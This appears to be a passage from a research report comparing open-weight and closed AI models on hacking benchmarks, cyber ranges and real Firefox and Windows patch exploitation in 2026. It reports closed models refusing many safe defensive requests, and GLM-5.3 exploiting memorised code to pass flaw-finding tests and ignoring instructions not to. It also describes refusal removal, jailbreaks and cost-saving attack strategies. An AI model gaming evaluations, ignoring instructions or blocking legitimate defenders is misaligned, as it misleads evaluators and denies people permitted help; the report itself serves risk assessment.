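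Choosing which extra code to include seems to work better than adding it by a fixed rule. In *DREA* (2026), a strong model proposes a possible flaw and directs a small local model to fetch the code that would confirm or refute it. The paper attributes most of its improvement in detection to this directed fetching. An attacker could save money in the same way, by having the small model do most of the reading.

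A search found no study that lengthens only the context window of an open-weight model and then counts the flaws the model finds. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It enlarges one small model's window from 4,096 tokens, but it measures how many inputs then fit. *Antaeus* (2026) compares closed models with and without code from the rest of the project, which tests the choice of context, not the length of the window. A harness can also help a model do well with a short window, and a model may use a long window badly, so a release threshold based on window length would be hard to justify.

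### The dispute over small models and Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it said had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities. Within days Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells AI security tools, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a good part of the same work. He took flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the relevant code and showed it to small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight.

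The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an outsider take over a machine running a common file-sharing service. All eight models recognised it in a single reply, without tools. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Finding a flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, required harder reasoning about arithmetic. Only gpt-oss-120b worked it out fully. Qwen3 32B, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, said the OpenBSD code was secure.

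Critics replied that Fort had done the hard part for the models. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared Anthropic's task to finding a needle in a haystack, and Fort's to telling a needle from a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models knew where to look and had hints about what was wrong. In the prompt for the FreeBSD flaw, Fort did tell the models that the function handled network data and that the sender controlled a particular length, which points towards the mistake.

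A second test supports the critics. After a reader noticed that gpt-oss-20b also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

False alarms matter more as a model searches more code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones. It will produce about 100 false alarms along with one real finding. At the two-thirds false-alarm rate in Fort's test, it would produce more than 6,600. That rate is probably much too high for a whole program, because the test used freshly repaired functions, which resemble flawed ones more than ordinary code does.

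Fort had said from the start that his tests did not show models searching a whole codebase. He argued that a harness should do the locating, and that many cheap models reading everything can find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. He also pointed out that Anthropic's harness ranked files by how exposed they were to attack and used crashes to check the findings, so Mythos had not searched unaided either. How much of a problem false alarms are then depends on having such a check, which is easier for memory errors than for other kinds of flaw.

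AISLE then built such a scanner. *System Over Model* reports that AISLE tested it with six models on known flaws and on repaired code, and that some small open-weight models did surprisingly well. AISLE has a commercial interest in saying that the system matters more than the model, so outside tests are valuable. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models seemed to miss the flaw on the first run, though clearbluejar qualifies that result after a second run. Those files are a small part of an operating system, and choosing them already gave the models some help.

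As the critics say, recognising a flaw in one function is much easier than finding it in a whole program. But finding it isn't beyond all open-weight models, since the much larger GLM-5.1 found previously unknown flaws in the search that the APNIC post describes. Fort's result is best read as a lower bound on what attackers can get from small models once a good harness or a person has narrowed the search. A published fix also narrows the search by showing which lines changed, so the result applies more directly to the patch gap than to the search for zero-days.

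### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, letting a model work for longer usually helped little, because it got stuck early. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had changed. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed closed models 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times its usual limit. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

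AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so the model would gain an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

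The runs were still affordable, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that have already failed. An attacker would want to set the budget near the lowest point, but a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability needs a larger one.

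Tests with small token budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. The institute estimated that the best models complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long 80 per cent of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks 14 hours long at the same rate with 50 million. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes twelve hours, but the achievable task length clearly increases with the budget. Testing a model against a threshold for long autonomous operations therefore requires a large token budget.

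Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. Over the year before the study, estimated progress was about 60 per cent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. These experiments used closed models. If open-weight models follow the same path some months later, tests with a fixed small token budget will underestimate each new model's capabilities by more than they did the previous model's.

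More tokens help less when a model can't check its work. On HealthBench, a set of difficult medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. The same may be true of biological questions with no experiment or program to test the answer, whereas a model can run code to see whether it crashes.

### Progress curves on "The Last Ones"

AISI tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens used, up to 100 million per run. No model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of the models could finish the attack.

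AISI averaged ten runs of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The model reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and matched Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6 up to step 11. AISI reports that it then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. At list prices, a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far as GLM-5.2.

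A flat curve suggests that more tokens in the same harness would add little, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill or lost track of its plan. Checking where individual runs stopped would help distinguish the two. If nearly all stopped at the same step, a missing skill is the likelier cause, and an attacker who supplied a tool or instructions for that step might get the model past it. If they stopped at many different steps, the model was probably accumulating mistakes.

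Scores also level off when they are near the maximum. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and was still improving at 100 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview levelled off within the token budget, but at a high average. The older Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. A developer who reports that a model stopped improving therefore also needs to report the level it had reached.

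### Long chains and repeated attempts

Small differences in reliability become large over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model completes each with the same probability, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of finishing is then the probability of one step multiplied by itself 32 times:

- at 95 per cent a step, 0.95³² ≈ 0.19, or 19 per cent;
- at 99 per cent a step, 0.99³² ≈ 0.72, or 72 per cent.

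Raising the success rate of each step by four percentage points nearly quadruples the chance of completing the attack. In this simplified calculation, Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 runs correspond to a success rate of about 96 per cent per step. The real steps differ in difficulty, and a model that can notice and correct its mistakes is more likely to succeed at each one. A larger token budget helps partly because it allows more of these corrections.

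Attackers can raise their chance of success by running a model repeatedly. If each run has a 10 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65 per cent. Without independence, the gain can be much smaller. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10 per cent, but ten runs at each task would leave its success rate at 10 per cent. Repetition helps when failures come from bad luck or a poor early choice, but hardly helps when the model lacks something it needs.

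Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss-120b's results on professional capture-the-flag challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, 14 attempts would be enough. If every challenge were equally hard, needing 367 would imply a success rate of only about 0.4 per cent per attempt. More likely, the model solves some challenges quickly and others only after hundreds of failures, if ever. The figure of 367 is an extrapolation, so it is only a rough estimate.

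Two other ways of using extra computation barely helped. Best-of-k sampling, in which the model chose among several of its own proposals at each step of a hacking challenge, added no more than four percentage points, perhaps because a model that can't find the right action also struggles to recognise it. In biology, consensus, which takes the model's most common answer over many attempts at a multiple-choice question, brought no improvement. Consensus removes occasional slips, but if the model usually gives the same wrong answer, the most common answer will still be wrong. Repeated attempts at a hacking challenge have an advantage because one success is enough, and finding the flag proves it.

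An attacker with a fixed budget must also choose between one long run and several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared these choices on tasks outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, where models solve tasks by typing commands, dividing 10 million tokens among ten runs raised the success rate from 66 to 72 per cent. With a total below about 5 million tokens, one long run did better. The gain from splitting was smaller for newer models. Long runs are clearly better for "The Last Ones", since no model finished it on less than 30 million tokens and ten runs of 10 million would probably all fail.

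Hundreds of attempts are practical for an attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. The attacker downloads the program, runs it on their own computers and starts again after each failure. The attempts can run in parallel, an automatic check picks out any that produce a crash, and nobody else sees the failures. At the price AISI gives for DeepSeek V4-Pro, 367 runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $440.

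Each failed attempt on somebody else's live system can leave a trace. If every attempt has only an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, an attacker would get through 367 attempts unnoticed about 2.5 per cent of the time. A failed attempt may also crash the service, which makes the next one harder. Wallace and colleagues likewise expect that needing many trials will deter attackers who have to stay hidden, but not well-funded ones working in a sandbox, a closed test environment.

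A low success rate per attempt protects widely used software less than it protects a company's internal network. An attacker can install the same software privately, fail as often as necessary and then use only a working attack on the real target, whereas outsiders can't easily copy an internal network. A low success rate is therefore much less reassuring for vulnerability discovery and exploit building than for attacks on whole networks.

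## Comparative tests of released models

The risk a release adds depends on what attackers could already get, so evaluators run open-weight and closed models on the same tasks and compare the scores. They often state the result as a lag, the number of months between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar scores. Most estimates for 2026 put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. Results vary much more between individual tests. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model of July 2026, once completed a whole simulated network attack but could not finish any browser exploits.

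### How evaluators compute a lag

The simplest method is to find the closed model with the score nearest to the open-weight model's and calculate the time between their releases. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and AISI found that it did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the two releases 4.3 months apart.

Leading closed models come out months apart, so an open model's estimated lag can change a lot depending on which closed model it is matched with. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which gives a lag of five months. According to Import AI, AISI's chart places the model somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Matching it with GPT-5 would give a lag of eight months.

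The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares models by combining their results on several tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the method, item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit the models' successes and failures, then rescales them so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points stronger should solve it about 76 per cent of the time, and one 400 points stronger about 91 per cent.

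A single scale works only if roughly the same tasks are hard for all models. CAISI chose it because it was simple and predicted results well, but some of the center's scores fit it poorly. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges but clearly lower on ExploitBench.

Both methods treat the closed model's release date as the date its ability first existed. Companies finish and test their models before releasing them, so open-weight models are further behind the companies' internal models than the measured lag. The lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out, and it grows until someone releases a better open-weight model.

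The past lag between open-weight and closed models can't show when open-weight models will reach today's frontier. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was roughly as good at hacking as closed models had been in February. Between those months, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. If no open-weight model had matched those jumps for a year, the lag would have grown to a year even though no open-weight model had become less capable.

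Points on a capability scale don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed in general ability by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them about eight months apart.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI published its comparison in July 2026, after the weights of both models were public. On the 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. The matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task, so the small standard budget does not seem to have distorted the measured lag on these tasks.

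The open-weight models did worse on the cyber ranges. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not among the best closed models for hacking even at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag behind the frontier on this range must be more than seven months, although AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months covers both open-weight models. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them.

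In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. The claim that the gap has narrowed thus rests on two models from 2026 and on older results that AISI has only summarised. The older results are consistent with CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber, so much of the catching up probably happened in 2026.

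CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the weights came out. It found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2, in December 2025. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
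| ExploitBench (building exploits for known flaws) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hard capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language; not public) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing public software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

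GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one. The gap may be wider on the private test because that test is harder, or because models can learn public tasks during training. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found it significantly below Opus 4.6's on the private test.

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best closed models on science questions but scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. If novices lack knowledge most, an open-weight model could be closer to the frontier in helping them with biology than in hacking. But these were ordinary science questions, and the results are weak evidence of whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work.

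The open-weight models were also cheaper, both on the range and on single tasks. For tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculates that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, about 1/45 of the $12.50 for Opus 4.5, the closed model it most resembled.

This comparison leaves out every task that either model sometimes failed. On harder tasks, a cheap model may need so many attempts that it loses its cost advantage, or it may never succeed. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. Someone using their own hardware would face different costs. Even so, when a task is easy enough for both models, an attacker with a fixed budget can search far more code with DeepSeek V4-Pro than with Opus 4.5.

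### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, before the weights were available. According to TechInformed, Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The table includes the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

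| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited as far as running the attacker's own code, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 reached 60 per cent of the leaders' result on the range and 42 per cent on ExploitBench, but it produced no complete exploits. The range has planted weaknesses, and a model can get through it with standard tools and persistence. To finish a task on ExploitBench, a model has to build a working attack on one of the most heavily defended programs in common use. Someone who downloaded Kimi K3 could plausibly have used it to attack a small, badly maintained network but would have had little hope of getting a new browser exploit.

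Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. One success shows that Kimi K3 can complete the range, but it is weak evidence of how reliably, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

Closed models had also improved. Mythos Preview had the best ExploitBench score in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, at 57.2 per cent, so the gap between the best open-weight and closed scores grew from 36 to 44 points. This happened even though Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. The comparison is approximate, partly because the later figure for closed models is an average and GLM-5.2 scored 3 points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's own. Differences of a few points between separate tests are therefore weak evidence.

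The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at exploits than at general tasks. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of training on the output of Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so that output would contain few good examples of exploit building. This explanation is possible, but nobody has confirmed the accusation, and a developer that had trained little on exploits would get the same scores.

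### GLM-5.3

A few weeks later Z.AI released GLM-5.3, a model that could build complete exploits. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and, as Axios reported, held the weights back for two weeks. All the independent tests came out after the weights did.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The difference is small enough to be chance. On a private Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did.

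Anthropic competes with Z.AI and keeps the weights of its own Claude models closed, so outside confirmation is useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). This agrees with Z.AI's own reported increase from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench. The 54.4 is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

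The open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, a closed model announced on 7 April, but still trailed the best closed models. The leading US models in the July test built complete exploits for about half of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12 per cent of attempts, although the two tests counted success differently.

GLM-5.3 was a little over four months behind by that comparison. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government also put the lag at around four months and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for the same model, using a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. GLM-5.3 may be better at building exploits than at other kinds of hacking, which would lower its place on a broader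 index.

Tests by the security company Irregular gave similar results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and the company had first seen comparable progress in GPT-5.2, released about eight months before GLM-5.3. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests. The scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

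GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. It can run on a single server with several AI chips. Anthropic also tried a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and gave it public information about two known flaws in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention, for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. One success with expert guidance doesn't establish a success rate, but it suggests that even the cheaper version could help an attacker exploit users who have not yet installed a fix.

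### Refusals

GLM-5.2's refusal rate depends on how a tester words the request. The model refused most of the 30 single requests that CAISI gave it with an openly malicious purpose. It refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a victim. It also refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks.

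CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the results measure the model's safeguards rather than its skill. Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) often made the answers less detailed. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

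Refusals can bias a comparison of ability in either direction. CAISI turned off the filters around the closed models but left every model's refusal training in place, and it did not test any altered version of GLM-5.2. A model that refused some tasks would therefore have scored below its actual ability. The effect seems small for recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but complied after the request was repeated a few times.

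Comparisons with the filters off measure how far an open-weight model trails the best closed models' abilities, which ordinary attackers can't fully access. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) mostly tested the abilities available to customers. They took 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and hacking challenges and, for each, asked a model to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and then build an exploit.

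A proof of concept is more dangerous the less work it leaves for an attacker. Three security experts therefore rated each one from 1, an input that only triggers the flaw, to 4, something an attacker could use almost as it is. Saebo and colleagues counted proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe, along with all explanations, and everything else as risky. To check the ratings, they gave two open-weight models a finished proof of concept and asked for an exploit. With proofs rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro improved from 21 to 26. The experts gave the same rating only about half the time, but 82 per cent of their paired ratings agreed on whether a task was safe or risky.

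The main test gave seven closed and three open-weight models one attempt per request and 5 million tokens each. Among the open-weight models, GLM-5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. On risky requests with an automatic check, the open-weight models succeeded 59 to 64 per cent of the time. Five of the closed models refused every risky request, and the other two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded on 22 and 41 per cent respectively.

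The closed models scored lower because of refusals, not because they were less skilled. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78 per cent of the safe requests it accepted, a higher rate than any open-weight model achieved on all safe requests, though it accepted only the easier ones. The company's filters, or an automatic switch to another model, accounted for 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals. These protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights.

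An attacker who can't get past the filters may thus have nothing better than an open-weight model, which makes the lag a poor measure of marginal risk. But many of the vulnerabilities in CyberDualEval have public exploits that an attacker could download, so success on them is better evidence of a model's skill than of added danger from those flaws. The filters also hinder defenders. The five strictest closed models refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe requests, including every low-risk proof of concept.

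### Why rankings change between tests

A test can't separate models if its tasks are too easy or too hard for all of them. AISI's narrow tasks are near the limit of what they can measure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones with only 2.5 million tokens. Once an open-weight model also solves nearly all the tasks, they will no longer show whether it lags behind closed models that do the same.

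The same has happened with the ranges. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. A model that nearly finishes the old range can therefore be far behind the newest models.

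AISI published Zero Energy results only for these three OpenAI models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model might match it between January and April 2027. This assumes that a pattern from much easier tests will hold.

Memorised code can also change how models rank. Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original program can spot an inserted flaw by comparing the two versions. This would not help it find a real zero-day, because that flaw is already in the memorised version. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation inflates scores in general, and by more for whichever model has memorised more of the code.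 Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly told it not to.

Evaluators also put different amounts of effort into each model. CAISI got GLM-5.2's best mathematics scores by using a prompt supplied by Z.AI, and the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. Nobody knows how much a similar prompt would raise its hacking scores. Saebo and colleagues ran the closed models in tools built by their makers and the open-weight models in a generic harness, which probably put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. But they also ran GLM-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting and most of the closed models at a medium one.

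Token budgets with similar numbers can allow different amounts of work. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens for each capture-the-flag challenge, counting tokens the model writes in full, tokens it reads for the first time at 25 per cent, and tokens it rereads at 2 per cent. A model that only reread text could process almost 50 million tokens before reaching the limit. AISI's budget of 2.5 million tokens may allow more or less work than CAISI's, depending on how often a model rereads its context.

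A model's token budget can matter more than the lag between open-weight and closed models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a study by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length doubled about every 5.7 months, and open-weight models trailed closed ones by about the same period, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. Giving GPT-5.3-Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million raised its figure from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at that rate. If open-weight models gain similarly, an attacker willing to pay for a larger budget could do more with an open-weight model than a tester found with a better closed model on a smaller budget.

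The lack of defenders makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a guarded network. It may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, because a model that needs many attempts would set off more alarms. Zero Energy partly corrects this by running automated protection software, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off some Windows defences for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

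The successful models were fairly slow and expensive by the standards of the older range. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Runs this long would give a security team more chances to notice an intruder, but both sums are small for a criminal group that expects a ransom.

### Testing before the weights are public

The joint assessment of Kimi K3, which appeared four days before the weights, is the only independent test described here that preceded a model's release. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 after anyone could download it. The US, Japanese, Anthropic and Irregular tests of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks to two months after its weights were released, and CyberDualEval followed in November 2026.

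Evaluators may be able to run fewer tests on a model before its weights are released. Moonshot still controlled access to Kimi K3 when the two institutes tested it, and because of the way the company hosted the model, they could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone and was less certain than those for other models. For GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI could download the weights and run them on its own servers. Outside evaluators can test a model as thoroughly before its release only if the developer gives them the weights or something close to full access.

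## Evidence from real software, recorded attacks and trials with people

Evidence from software in daily use is stronger than evidence from benchmarks, but there is less of it. In the clearest result, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Attackers have also used AI agents against hundreds of organisations, but published accounts seldom include the name of the model the agents ran on. In a randomised trial, novices with AI models completed biology laboratory work about as often as novices without them.

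### How a published fix becomes an attack

The patch gap often opens before users can install the fix, because open-source projects usually publish it in their code repository before they ship the new version. Security researchers call a flaw made public this way an N-day, where N is the number of days since it became public.

Building such an attack used to take weeks. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and then measures how much Anthropic's models speed up the work.

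The researchers chose 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine from versions released in February and March 2026. For each fix, they gave the closed model Claude Mythos Preview the changed code, the name of the component, the severity rating from Firefox's maker, Mozilla, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access and no description of the flaw. It built 8 working exploits without human help. It also built 8 exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. When the researchers turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's publicly available models, those models also built some exploits, but fewer.

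For the Firefox fixes, the median time between publication and release was 19 days. Firefox updates automatically, so attackers probably have more time with most other software.

The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Xiao and colleagues told the model which change was the security fix, and ran the exploits against the JavaScript engine alone. In a complete browser, an attacker who controls the engine still has to get past further defences to reach the user's files.

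### Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) removed both of these simplifications and used the open-weight GLM-5.3. Their target was the whole browser. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The stolen file could contain saved passwords, or cookies that let the attacker log in to websites as the victim.

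The model also had to find the useful fixes itself. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no further help.

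The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. In one case the model found a fix for a memory error and used the error to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It kept diagnosing crashes and dropping failed approaches until it had a working chain of several stages.

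Ament and colleagues report that every attack on the most recent versions used a published fix together with a zero-day, a separate flaw that nobody had disclosed. The model rediscovered this zero-day in every run, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The six successes shared this flaw, so they are less independent than they look. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October in Firefox 159.0, so the next attacker will need a different way past the same protections.

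The $1,000 figure leaves out the preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Some of that money went toward making the experiment safe and fair, which an attacker would not bother to do. But Ament and colleagues, who meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, are researchers with a large budget, and they did not test whether a beginner could set up the same system.

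An attacker would also need to bring people to the page, avoid detection and use the stolen data before the victims noticed. Xiao and colleagues make a similar point about N-day attacks in general, but add that scarce expertise had limited exploit development more than any other step. Criminals already know how to lure people to websites, so the remaining steps are more familiar to them than the one GLM-5.3 automated.

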